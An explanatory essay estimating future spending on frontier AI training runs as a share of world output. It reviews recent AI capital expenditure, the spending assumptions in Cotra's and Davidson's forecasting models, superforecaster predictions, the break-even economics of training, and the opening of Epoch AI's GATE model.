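# How much the world would spend on frontier AI training runs as AI automates the economy

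## What spending on a training run means, and how large AI investment is today

A training run is the computation that sets an AI model's parameters, the numbers (often many billions) that determine what the model produces from a given input. A large run uses thousands of specialised chips at once for weeks or months, and developers pay for the chips, the electricity and the buildings. Larger runs have generally produced more capable models, so forecasts of AI progress depend partly on how much developers will spend on the largest runs. In 2026 that spending is roughly a few thousandths of 1% of world output. It could rise to 1% or more if AI came to do much of the work that employers now pay people to do, because a better model would then be worth far more and developers would have far more income to spend on training it.

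### Terms

The final run is the training run that produces the model a company releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list the work that comes before it: running experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and training whole models that the company never releases. Developers divide their compute, or computing power, between research and inference. Research compute is the compute used to create models, including final runs. Inference is running a finished model to do work, such as answering a question or writing a program.

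Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends in a year on lasting equipment. AI capex is the part spent on chips, data centres and their power supply, regardless of who uses them. Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The AI investment share is AI capex as a fraction of GWP or, where stated, of one country's GDP. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a developer finds a method that reaches the same result with half the operations, its effective compute doubles even though its chips are the same.

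### Rental cost and purchase cost

There are two common ways to put a price on a run. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, mostly rent their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter article from a research institute that tracks trends in AI. For a renter the cost of a run is the number of chip-hours times the hourly price. Denain and Wu use this formula:

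> cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. For an Nvidia H800 chip, they assume a peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a utilisation of 15% to 35% in the main phase of training, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 30% utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 94 million chip-hours and costs about $190 million. The cost of the same run ranges from $120 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour to $560 million at 15% utilisation and $3.00 an hour, so even the rental figure is uncertain by a factor of four or five when a company has not disclosed its terms.

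The other method counts the purchase price of the whole cluster. If a cluster costs $10 billion and lasts four years, spreading the price evenly gives a yearly rental of $2.5 billion, a quarter of the purchase price. Actual rents must be higher because the owner wants a return on the money. At a return of 10%, four equal yearly payments of about $3.2 billion recover the outlay. Rents on old chips also fall as newer chips arrive. Epoch AI puts the historical improvement in computation per dollar at about 30% a year; if the rent on an existing chip falls at the matching rate, the owner must collect about $4.3 billion in the first year. The purchase price is therefore between two and four times a year's rental, before electricity and staff, which raise the rent further.

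A longer useful life widens the gap. Alphabet, Google's parent company, puts the useful life of its servers and networking equipment at six years, according to remarks quoted in *Follow the CAPEX*, an investor's blog (Fitzgerald, 2026). Rents also rise with scarcity. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that hourly prices had risen by about 30% that year, whereas the calculation above assumes a steady decline.

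Most runs take less than a year, which affects their cost more than the interest rate does. If the $10 billion cluster spends three months on a run, and its price is spread evenly over a four-year life, that run costs $625 million, one sixteenth of the purchase price. A "ten-billion-dollar run" could therefore mean a run on a cluster that cost $10 billion, or a run that uses $10 billion worth of cluster time. The yearly basis suits comparisons with GWP, which is also a yearly sum. The purchase price better indicates how much capital somebody has to raise before the run can start.

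### The four factors behind the cost of a run

The cost of the largest run breaks down into four parts:

> cost of the largest run = GWP × AI investment share × the leading developer's part of all compute × the part of that compute used in the final run

Epoch AI expects total AI capex, the product of the first two factors, to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. It also estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. That share of capex would be $100–150 billion, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Much of the difference arises because capex is the full purchase price of equipment that will work for several years. If each purchase is instead spread evenly over four years, and capex grows by 70% a year, the annual charge for all the equipment in use is only a little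 over half of the latest year's capex. This lowers the estimate to roughly $55–80 billion. Using raw capex in the formula therefore overstates yearly costs about twofold when capex is growing this fast, and the error shrinks as growth slows.

If the leading developer has a compute budget of $50 billion and the final run takes 5% of it, the run costs $2.5 billion, or about 0.002% of GWP. A run at 1% of GWP would cost more than 400 times as much. The true share of compute is uncertain. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's final runs took about a tenth of its research compute in 2024, which excludes inference.

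No single factor can supply that increase. With the leader holding one eighth of the world's compute and using one twentieth of that for the final run, AI investment would have to exceed GWP for one run to cost 1% of GWP. If the leader instead held half of all compute and put half of that into one run, an investment share of 4% would be enough. The last two factors cannot exceed one, so a run's share of GWP cannot exceed the AI investment share.

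Each factor can rise for different reasons. GWP is already growing, and would grow faster if AI raised output. The investment share depends on the returns investors expect, on rivalry among developers and states, and on how many chips factories can make. A developer's share of all compute rises when its revenue grows faster than the industry's, or when smaller competitors drop out. The share used for the final run depends on how the developer divides its chips between experiments, training and customers. A model that earns more money may raise the first three factors at once.

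A run's training compute is its cost multiplied by the computation that a dollar buys, and its effective compute is its training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Computation per dollar has historically grown by 30% a year, a rate at which a fixed budget buys twice as much after about two years and eight months. OpenAI's total computing power grew much faster, around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. For the compute in a training run to grow fourfold a year while chips improve by 30%, spending on the run has to roughly triple every year. The budget therefore matters a lot to forecasts, because cheaper chips alone would sustain only a small part of the recent growth.

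### AI capex from 2022 to 2027

The most careful yearly series is in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Wachter and Wachter add up the capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Their figures through 2025 come from company accounts. The 2026 figures are based on management forecasts, except Microsoft's, which is based on analysts' compilations. They estimated the 2027 figures themselves from contracts, leases and planned capacity.

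| Year | Capex ($ billion) | Share of US GDP (%) | Approximate share of GWP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 2023 | 150 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2025 | 381 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| 2026, all AI capex (Epoch AI) | about 1,000 | 3 | almost 1 |

The GWP shares for the five firms and the GDP share for 2023 are calculated on the basis that the United States produces roughly a quarter of world output. Epoch AI's row is higher because it covers the whole industry. Its total agrees with the market-research firm Dell'Oro's forecast of more than $1 trillion in global data-centre capex for 2026, reported in IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026).

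The US GDP column needs care because it divides the companies' worldwide spending by one country's output. Wachter and Wachter call their ratios approximate for this reason. In a separate estimate of data-centre spending, Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of the large cloud companies' capex is spent in the United States. Applying that share to the 2026 forecast reduces it from 2.4% of US GDP to about 1.7%. The GWP column avoids the problem because both spending and output are global.

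The totals also include spending on things other than AI. Most of the $155 billion of 2022 predates the boom and includes warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud services. Even in the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion, according to Fitzgerald's figures. But the five-firm total leaves out xAI and the smaller specialised cloud companies, which Wachter and Wachter put at $38 billion in 2025. This omission is becoming more serious because SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to invest $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the *Financial Times*.

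Rising prices are a bigger obstacle to inferring computation from capex. The market-research firm TrendForce expects memory chips to take 47% of the major cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027, as reported in Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026). Contract prices for server memory rose by 64% in the second half of 2025. TrendForce also forecast a 50% rise in total capex for 2027, and the two forecasts together imply that spending on everything except memory would fall by about a tenth. Some of the extra spending on memory buys more capacity, but if capex doubles in these years, that does not mean companies are buying twice as much computation.

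The companies' reports of October 2026 put the year's spending above the forecasts in the table. Amazon expects about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion (Meta, 2026). Fitzgerald puts the total for the four at $720–740 billion, compared with $690 billion for the same firms in Wachter and Wachter's series. Adding Oracle's $65 billion would bring the total to about 2.5% of US GDP. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft had lowered its figure by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late, and that its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

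None of the four had given a number for 2027 in these reports. Amazon said that it would spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet that its capex would "increase significantly". Outside forecasts differ mainly in which companies they include:

- Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, cites an S&P Global forecast of $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027 for technology infrastructure.
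- UBS, a bank, expects $1 trillion and then $1.4 trillion of AI capex, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*.
- TrendForce's total for nine American and Chinese firms is $957 billion, then more than $1.5 trillion, as given in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

The financial forecasts flatten after 2027. UBS forecasts only $1.5 trillion for 2028, and the consensus in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year through 2030. Flat spending would be a falling share of a growing economy. These forecasts are weak evidence of a plateau, because analysts have so often revised them upwards. As recently as May, TrendForce (2026) expected $830 billion from the same nine firms. But a training run at 1% of GWP is still well outside what financial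 analysts currently expect.

Funding has also become tighter. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports a calculation by the ratings agency Moody's that the five large firms and CoreWeave, a specialised cloud company, generated $644 billion of cash after dividends in the year to June 2026. That is less than Moody's expected them to invest in 2026, which was at least $800 billion. In the third quarter Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all spent more cash than they took in, and Meta announced plans to raise about $95 billion by selling shares. A further rise in the investment share will depend more on lenders and shareholders than the rise since 2022 did.

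### Earlier investment booms

Wachter and Wachter put the peak of the late-1990s boom in telecommunications investment at about 1.5% of US GDP. Spending by the five technology firms was just below that level in 2025, and the forecast for 2026 exceeds it "by a wide margin". The margin is much narrower for spending inside the United States alone, which is forecast at about 1.7% of GDP.

Vanguard's comparison, which includes the railways, tracks each boom in percentage points from its first year. Railways and post-war car manufacturing both peaked at around 1.3 points near the fifth year, and telecoms peaked at around 1.2 points a little later. AI investment had reached about 1.1 points between its third and fourth years. By this measure, the AI boom is still smaller than the railway boom but has grown more quickly. A single training run at 1% of GWP would be about 4% of US GDP, more than twice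 the telecoms peak.

Railway track and optical fibre can stay in service for decades after construction stops, but much of the equipment in an AI data centre wears out or becomes obsolete within a few years. Alphabet said that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, which have the six-year lives mentioned above, and the remaining 35% to data centres with lives of seven to 40 years. A developer has to replace most of its hardware every four to six years to maintain its computing power, so very large runs can continue only if the investment share stays high.

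## How forecasting models have set the share of output spent on training

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability usually need a figure for the largest training budget in each future year. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed an influential rule for this in her 2020 report on "biological anchors". The rule has a starting sum, a doubling time and a ceiling set as a share of output. Later forecasters changed the numbers, and some set the ceiling as a share of a different total, but most kept this form.

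### Cotra's spending rule

Cotra wanted to find the year when somebody could first afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that makes the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. She used comparisons with biological systems such as the brain to estimate how much computation the training run would need with 2020 algorithms. She then projected the effective compute of each year's largest training run from its budget, the computation a dollar buys and the efficiency of algorithms. The run for transformative AI becomes affordable when this projection reaches the requirement.

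Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, describes the rule for the money:

1. The most expensive run of 2025 costs $1 billion, in 2020 prices.
2. Spending then doubles every 2 to 2.5 years.
3. Once the run costs 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, spending grows only as fast as that economy, at 3% a year.

Cotra's two doubling times come from different stages of her work. She first estimated how much companies would pay for a whole project to build a transformative model, and how much of that would go on compute for the final training run. Working back from that compute spending to $1 billion in 2025, she got a doubling time of two years for 2025 to 2040. She expected doublings to take longer after that, as spending approached the ceiling. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), which builds on her model, gives 2.5 years as the single doubling time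 in her best-guess spreadsheet. A constant 2.5 years can therefore approximate growth that starts faster and then slows.

The proxy works well at the end of the path but poorly in the middle. The table applies the rule to US GDP, starting at $21 trillion in 2020 and growing 3% a year.

| Year | Doubling every 2.5 years ($ billion) | Doubling every 2 years ($ billion) | Ceiling, 1% of US GDP ($ billion) |
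|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1 | 1 | 243 |
| 2030 | 4 | 6 | 282 |
| 2040 | 64 | 181 | 379 |
| 2050 | 510 | 510 | 510 |

Spending reaches the ceiling in 2047 with the slower doubling and in 2042 with the faster one, so both columns show $510 billion for 2050. The 2040 figures differ by a factor of nearly three. On the slower path, spending rises from 0.014% of US GDP in 2030 to 0.17% in 2040 and 1% in 2050. Cotra's ceiling is only about 0.25% of world output, so no training run ever reaches 1% of world output under her rule.

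### Objections to the inputs

An error in the starting sum changes when spending reaches every later figure below the ceiling. If the largest run of 2025 cost $500 million instead of $1 billion, spending reaches each of those figures one doubling time late, a delay of two years or a little more. The starting sum is also hard to check, because the developer of the most expensive run may never release it. Cotra expected this, and thought that such runs would cost two to eight times as much as released ones. By 2022 she had become less confident that anybody would spend $1 billion on a run by 2025.

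Cotra worked out the doubling time from a guess about the budget for a training run in 2040. She assumed that companies would by then have the incentive to build a transformative model, and a forecaster who doubts this has no reason to accept her budget. Large disagreements about the 2040 budget also produce only small differences in the doubling time. A $181 billion run in 2040 implies a doubling time of two years, a $64 billion run implies 2.5 years, and a $32 billion run implies three years.

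The usual precedents for the ceiling on training spending are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, each of which cost about 0.4% of US GDP in its most expensive year. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in total, a little under 1% of one year's GDP at the time. These programmes show that a rich country will spend a noticeable share of its income on one technical goal when its government thinks the stakes are high enough. They support a ceiling somewhat below 1% of GDP a year, since neither programme cost even half that in any year.

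The comparison also understates how large a project the training run would require, because the figures for Manhattan and Apollo cover whole projects, including laboratories, factories, staff and failed designs, while a run is only one part of a project. If final runs take a tenth of research compute, as Denain and Wu estimate OpenAI's did in 2024, a final run costing 1% of GDP would need research compute costing 10% of GDP. To avoid spending that much, a developer would have to put a much larger share of its compute into the final run than OpenAI did.

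However, Congress paid for both programmes, and the return was military or political rather than financial. A trained model can bring in revenue within months, and its developer can then use the same chips to serve customers or train the next model. Commercial booms are a closer precedent in this respect, and investment in the telecoms boom peaked above Cotra's 1%. But that was investment by a whole industry, while a training run is only one of the uses a single developer has for its equipment.

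National GDP is the natural base for a spending ceiling if the precedent is a government programme, because a government can tax its own country's income but not the world's. The argument is weaker for companies, since American developers sell to customers abroad, borrow from foreign lenders and have foreign shareholders. A ceiling of 1% of GWP would let them spend about four times as much as a ceiling of 1% of US GDP.

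The assumed 3% growth rate matters little unless AI changes it. At 2% a year from 2020, the ceiling in 2050 would be about $380 billion instead of $510 billion. If growth instead rose to 10% a year in 2040, the ceiling would be about $980 billion by 2050, and spending on the 2.5-year path would have only just reached it. Cotra was modelling the years before transformative AI arrives, for which ordinary growth is a reasonable assumption. It is less reasonable if weaker systems speed up the economy first.

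### What the superforecasters expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people answered forecasting questions about catastrophic risks. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. About 30 of the superforecasters estimated how much the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Their median for 2024 was $35 million, and Hadshar calculates from their medians for 2024 and 2050 that they expected spending to double every 8.4 years.

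At that pace, the largest run would cost about $57 million in 2030, $130 million in 2040 and $300 million in 2050. Cotra's figure for 2050 is about 1,700 times higher.

The two forecasts used different methods. Cotra started from what it would be worth paying for a transformative model and worked backwards. Many of the superforecasters estimated what runs cost at the time and applied a modest multiplier. They also did not mention unreleased runs in their reasoning, although the question covered them. Hadshar points out that even multiplying their forecast by Cotra's factor of two to eight would have left it well below $1 billion. It would have come closer to Cotra's conservative forecast of $300 million.

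With Cotra's own inputs, her model gives about a 46% probability that the compute for transformative AI is attainable by 2050. With the superforecasters' medians for spending, chip prices and algorithms, it gives about 20%, and the corresponding median date for transformative AI moves from 2050 to about 2090. Hadshar finds that the doubling time of spending causes more of this difference than any other input.

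The superforecasters expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years, against Cotra's 2.5, and they started from a higher price. If these trends continue to 2050, a dollar buys roughly 70 times less computation than on Cotra's assumptions. The dollar amounts themselves differ by a factor of 1,700. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, but not by nearly enough to make up for these differences.

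The superforecasters gave transformative AI only a 3.75% probability by 2070, although Cotra's model gives about 35% with their inputs. Their spending forecast may partly reflect this doubt, since people who think AI probably won't transform the economy have little reason to expect enormous training budgets.

### The score so far

The superforecasters' median for 2024 was far too low. Hadshar called it inaccurate as early as 2023, based on Epoch AI's cost estimate for the most expensive run to date. Meta reported using about 31 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $62 million. Other developers spent more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Assuming a tenth of that went to final training runs, those runs cost $500 million in total. If one run accounted for most of that, the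 superforecasters' median was too low by a factor of about ten.

Cotra's central forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was too high, but by a smaller margin. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025 after one of the largest known training runs, cost about $490 million to train. That is about $400 million in the 2020 prices Cotra used, so her central forecast was about two and a half times too high. Her conservative forecast of $300 million was closer. An undisclosed run may have cost more than Grok 4, in which case the error in her central forecast was smaller.

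Spending is growing faster than in either forecast. On Cotra's 2.5-year path, the largest run of 2026 costs $1.3 billion in 2020 prices. The earlier estimate of $2.5 billion for a leading developer is about $2 billion in 2020 prices. That estimate assumes the final run takes 5% of the compute budget, and at 3% the run would fall slightly below Cotra's path. But the superforecasters did not expect a run to cost $300 million until 2050, and at least one developer had passed that by 2025. Two or three years of data are too few to test Cotra's forecast for 2040, but they show that applying a modest multiplier to current costs failed as a forecasting method within about two years.

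### Davidson's "wake-up"

Under Cotra's rule, spending rises smoothly regardless of what AI can do at the time. Davidson thought this was unrealistic. He expected AI to add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output before it could do everything people can, but annual AI investment was in the tens of billions when he wrote. He concluded that governments, militaries and the heads of large technology companies had not yet acted on what AI would be worth. He expected them to "wake up" at some point, after which money would come in as fast as the industry could use it.

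This is the spending part of his Full Takeoff Model, which simulates how AI and the economy speed each other up. The model mainly estimates how long the world would take to go from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earn for doing them, to AI that can do all of them. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median estimate of 3.6 years for this period and a median end date of 2045.

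Davidson says the wake-up in AI investment will come at the latest when AI is producing tens of trillions of dollars a year, and probably much earlier, when impressive demonstrations make the potential obvious. He sets no numerical trigger, but thinks the wake-up will very likely have happened by the time AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks. He reasons that if AI takes over a fifth of the work, the same people can concentrate on the other four fifths. Each remaining task then gets 25% more labour, and once capital has grown to match, output is 25% higher, an increase worth about $20 trillion a year when he wrote. He notes that the estimate could be out by a factor of two in either direction.

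After the wake-up, the budget of the largest run grows because the world makes more chips and a larger share of them goes into that run. Davidson gives both growth rates as continuously compounded rates, so 22% means an increase of 25% over a year, and the two rates can be added to get the growth rate of the budget. His central figures are 22% for the world's chips and 75% for the largest run's share of them. Together they make 97%, which multiplies the budget by 2.6 each year. When the share can rise no further, the budget's growth rate falls to 22%.

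Davidson's 22% is roughly the average of the midpoints of three ranges: 15% to 30%, based on the revenue of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker; 20% to 30%, based on munitions production in the Second World War; and 10% to 25%, based on the time needed to build a chip factory. He called his numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data" and would have been surprised by a true figure below 10% or above 40%.

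His forecast for the share of chips used in one run starts from the period 2012 to 2018, when he estimates that the share grew tenfold every 18 months. He expected engineering difficulties to slow this to tenfold every two years, a rate of about 110%. His summary figures instead use 75%, or tenfold every three years, and he does not explain the change.

### The ceiling on spending

The ceiling also has two parts. Davidson assumes that world spending on compute rises until it reaches 10% of GWP. About 60% of GDP goes to wages, and if AI does the work human brains do now, the economy might pay a similar share to rent the chips AI runs on. He lowers the 60% to 10% because running AI has other costs, and because AI's share of income may be smaller than that of workers today if something other than thinking limits production. The size of the reduction is a judgement, and in other passages he uses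 a ceiling of 30% of GWP.

Davidson then sets the largest realistic run at about 10% of the world's compute, for example 30% of all suitable chips working on one run for four months. Ten per cent of 10% is 1% of GWP. With the higher ceiling of 30%, the run could cost 3% of GWP, which he calls "a lot" next to Cotra's 0.25%. He defends it by arguing that the run would take place in a world where AI already produces tens of trillions of dollars a year.

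These assumptions cap a training run at 1% of GWP, a level the model does not usually reach. Davidson notes that AI able to do all cognitive tasks typically appears in the simulation before compute spending reaches 10% of GWP. The cap seldom affects when such AI appears, and the growth rates matter much more.

### How the result changes with the assumptions

In the calculations for the table below, we assume that the wake-up happens immediately, starting from the $2.5 billion training run of 2026. That run takes 0.6% of the $400 billion the world spends on compute, so its share can grow 16-fold before it reaches 10%. We also assume that GWP starts at $120 trillion and grows 3% a year, with no speed-up from AI.

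| Growth of world chips | Growth of the run's share | Run after 3 years | Run after 10 years | Years until a run costs 1% of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 75% | $46 billion | $360 billion | 18 |
| 22% | 110% | $77 billion | $360 billion | 18 |
| 40% | 75% | $79 billion | $1.6 trillion | 9 |
| 10% | 75% | $32 billion | $110 billion | 49 |

The inconsistency between 75% and 110% affects only the first few years, because the share reaches its limit within four years either way. After that, the budget can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Across the range that Davidson considered plausible for chip production, a training run reaches 1% of GWP after anywhere from nine to nearly fifty years. If the ceiling is 30% of GWP, spending on the central path reaches 3% of GWP after about 24 years.

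How much further the share can rise also affects how fast AI improves. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs about 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20% of them, though a factor of ten or of a hundred million would not surprise him. At Cotra's growth rates for spending, chips and algorithms, that increase takes 11 years, or 15 once spending has reached her ceiling. At Davidson's post-wake-up rates, with computation per dollar still growing at about 25%, it takes about six years if one run's share of the world's chips can grow a hundredfold, nine if it can grow only tenfold, and about 12 if it can't grow at all.

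He concludes from this that if developers scale up early, while AI is still weak, they use up the room to scale further, and later progress is slower. If they wait until AI can almost do most work, one company could buy most of a leading chipmaker's output for a year and train a model with a hundred times more compute than any before it.

All these calculations leave out AI's own effect on research and economic growth. In the full model, AI does part of the research on chips and algorithms, and any extra growth in GWP raises the growth rate of compute spending by the same number of percentage points. With these effects, going from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them takes 5 years in Davidson's middle scenario, compared with 14 years when only human investment increases.

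### Objections to Davidson's model

Davidson's model uses spending on compute as a measure of the number of chips and ignores the rise in chip prices that a surge in demand would cause. He admits that this makes his spending figures too low. The price effect matters for 2026, when memory prices account for a good part of the increase in capex. A budget in current dollars could reach 1% of GWP well before the number of chips had grown as much as the table implies.

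Events since 2022 suggest that Davidson's growth rates were cautious. The five large technology companies are on course to roughly double their capex in 2026, an instantaneous growth rate of nearly 70%, compared with his 22%. Part of this growth comes from higher prices, and part from factories switching from other chips to AI chips, which cannot continue once most of the capacity has switched. Even so, single companies were planning to invest more than $100 billion a year within a few years of Davidson writing that somebody who wanted to buy that amount of AI chips at once "simply couldn't". Like Cotra, he expected the largest training run of 2030 to cost about $4 billion, and the leading developers may be spending more than half that on a run in 2026.

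We can't tell from these comparisons whether the wake-up has already happened, because the model doesn't specify an observable sign of it. Investors are behaving much as he said they would afterwards. But AI was not adding tens of trillions of dollars to output when they started behaving this way, so either the demonstrations persuaded them, as he thought likely, or this is an ordinary investment boom that could end. An external reviewer objected in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that nobody had tested the model against the past. The reviewer suggested running it from 2012 to see how well it predicted the next ten years, and looking for surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027.

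A more basic gap is that no firm in the model decides whether a run is worth its cost. Asked about this after the report came out, Davidson called it a significant weakness. He had assumed that investment would rise once enough important actors woke up, without working out whether investing would be profitable for them. He said this assumption could fail if AI companies captured so little of the value they create that they could not raise money for runs much above $5 billion, even after everyone had understood what AI could do. If spending per run starts at $2.5 billion, his assumptions take it past $5 billion within a year of the wake-up. The table's figures beyond the first year therefore depend on developers collecting enough revenue, or persuading investors that they will. Epoch AI's later GATE model derives investment from expected returns instead of assuming it.

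### The Direct Approach and the AI Futures models

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model of 2023 replaced Cotra's biological comparisons with scaling laws, which are measured relations between a model's training compute and how well it predicts text. Spending on the largest run is modeled much as it was in Cotra's work, growing at a steady rate until it reaches a maximum share of output. The maximum is a share of GWP, which removes the objection that companies can raise money abroad. The user can change both the growth rate and the maximum, but still has to decide what share of GWP the world would spend on one run.

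The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, instead uses a fixed projection of compute as an input to its 2025 and 2026 models, which forecast when AI will automate AI research. The projection grows more slowly in later years because the forecasters think investment and chip production cannot keep multiplying at recent rates. This approach is reasonable for a forecast in which the important events happen within a few years, because budgets in those years depend largely on chips and buildings that companies have already ordered. It is less suited to a slower transition because the models leave out the automation of the wider economy. The projected compute would be the same whether AI earned several trillion dollars a year by doing ordinary jobs or earned nothing.

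## How much spending the value of automation could justify

A developer breaks even on a training run if the finished AI model earns, over its useful life, at least the cost of the run plus a return for the investors who paid for it. No firm in Davidson's model weighs the cost of a run against the money it will bring in.

### One developer's break-even

Training is a fixed cost, which the developer pays once however much work the model later does. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper on Epoch AI's economic model, describes a trained model's parameters as "non-rival", meaning that any number of users can share them without using them up. The developer can copy the parameters onto as many chips as it has. Inference is a variable cost, because each extra hour of work needs extra chip time. A $10 billion run is therefore a bad investment if the model does the work of a few thousand people, but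 could be a very good one if it does the work of tens of millions.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the pay of all the world's workers at about $50 trillion a year. Suppose one model does a tenth of this work, and its developer keeps 5% of the value after paying for inference:

> yearly earnings = world pay × share of work automated × value capture
>
> $50 trillion × 10% × 5% = $250 billion

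The 5% is an assumption. It would hold, for example, if customers paid 15% of what human workers would have cost them and running the model used up two thirds of that revenue. If the model does half of all work on the same terms, the developer earns $1.25 trillion a year, about 1% of GWP.

| Share of work automated | Earnings at 1% capture | Earnings at 5% capture | Earnings at 20% capture |
|---|---|---|---|
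| 10% | $50 billion | $250 billion | $1 trillion |
| 50% | $250 billion | $1.25 trillion | $5 trillion |
| 100% | $500 billion | $2.5 trillion | $10 trillion |

To earn 1% of GWP in a year, a developer needs a capture rate that, multiplied by the share of work automated, gives about 2.4%. Automating 12% of work is enough if the developer captures 20% of the value, but at 1% capture even full automation falls well short. The results depend less on the figure for world pay. If pay is 60% of GWP, as Davidson assumed, it comes to about $70 trillion and every entry in the table rises by about 40%.

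A longer useful life also justifies a larger single training run. With half of all work automated and 5% capture, a model that lasts six months before a better one replaces it earns about $625 billion, or 0.5% of GWP. One that lasts two years earns $2.5 trillion, which is worth about $2 trillion at the start to investors who want a 15% annual return. Useful life has much less effect on average yearly spending, because a developer whose models last six months has to train two a year.

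These sums have to cover all of the developer's research. If final runs take a tenth of research compute, as OpenAI's did in 2024 by Denain and Wu's estimate, earnings of $1.25 trillion justify spending about $125 billion a year on final runs. A developer that gives the model a 50% chance of working as hoped can justify half that amount.

Companies would need far less automation than in the second row of the table to justify the training runs they might attempt this decade. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* extrapolates investment in frontier training to more than $100 billion in 2030, and finds that developers' revenues would match that investment if they keep growing at recent rates. If a developer captures 5% of the value of the work its model does, the model has to do about 4% of the world's paid work to earn $100 billion in a year.

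*The economics of AI scale*, by the investment manager PIMCO, considers an AI industry with revenue of $1.2 trillion a year. It calculates that if customers paid for this entirely from savings on labour, the share of US national income paid to workers would have to fall by 4 percentage points. A fall of this size has a precedent, since the share fell by 5 points between 2000 and 2010, when much American manufacturing moved abroad. But PIMCO counts only the income that moves from workers to owners of capital. If AI companies received 5% of the value of the work they automated, they would have to automate $24 trillion of work, nearly half of world pay, to earn $1.2 trillion.

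### The value of bringing automation forward

The break-even calculation assumes a fixed date for automation. But a larger budget could bring that date forward, and Potlogea and Ho argue that this could justify huge investments long before AI earns much. For the mathematics, they cite Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 report by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues. The report is mainly about how large a training run will be physically possible, and it concludes that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations is likely to be feasible by 2030. At the rental price per operation used earlier for a run of 10²⁶ operations, this would cost $380 billion today, or about $130 billion in 2030 if computation per dollar improves by 30% a year.

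Suppose that AI will be able to do all paid work in ten years, and that extra spending now would shorten this to nine. The world would gain one more year of automated work, worth roughly $50 trillion at current wages. Discounted at 5% a year, that is worth about $31 trillion today, so a world government could sensibly pay a large part of one year's GWP for it. A developer that captures 5% of the value and has to offer investors a 15% annual return would pay at most about $0.6 trillion.

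The two figures differ by a factor of 50, although both come from the same forecast of what AI will do. Value capture accounts for a factor of 20 and the higher discount rate for the rest. So even a correct estimate of what automation is worth to the world is a poor guide to what any company will spend.

### How GATE works

GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, is an attempt to calculate the whole world's best level of AI investment. The person deciding is an imaginary "social planner" who controls the economy. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, conventional capital such as factories and roads, AI hardware, hardware research and software research. The planner also divides the available compute between training and inference, with the aim of maximising

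> ∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person in year t and g is population growth, set at 0.25% a year. The planner discounts future well-being at a rate β of 5%. The parameter η determines how fast an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer. At the default of 1.45, someone who consumes twice as much as another person gets a little over a third as much benefit from an extra dollar.

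Under this objective, the planner requires a high return on investment, roughly β plus η times the growth rate of consumption per person. This is about 9% when consumption grows at 3% a year, and 38% when it grows at 23%. The required return rises with growth because the planner has less reason to ask people to give up consumption today if they will soon be much richer.

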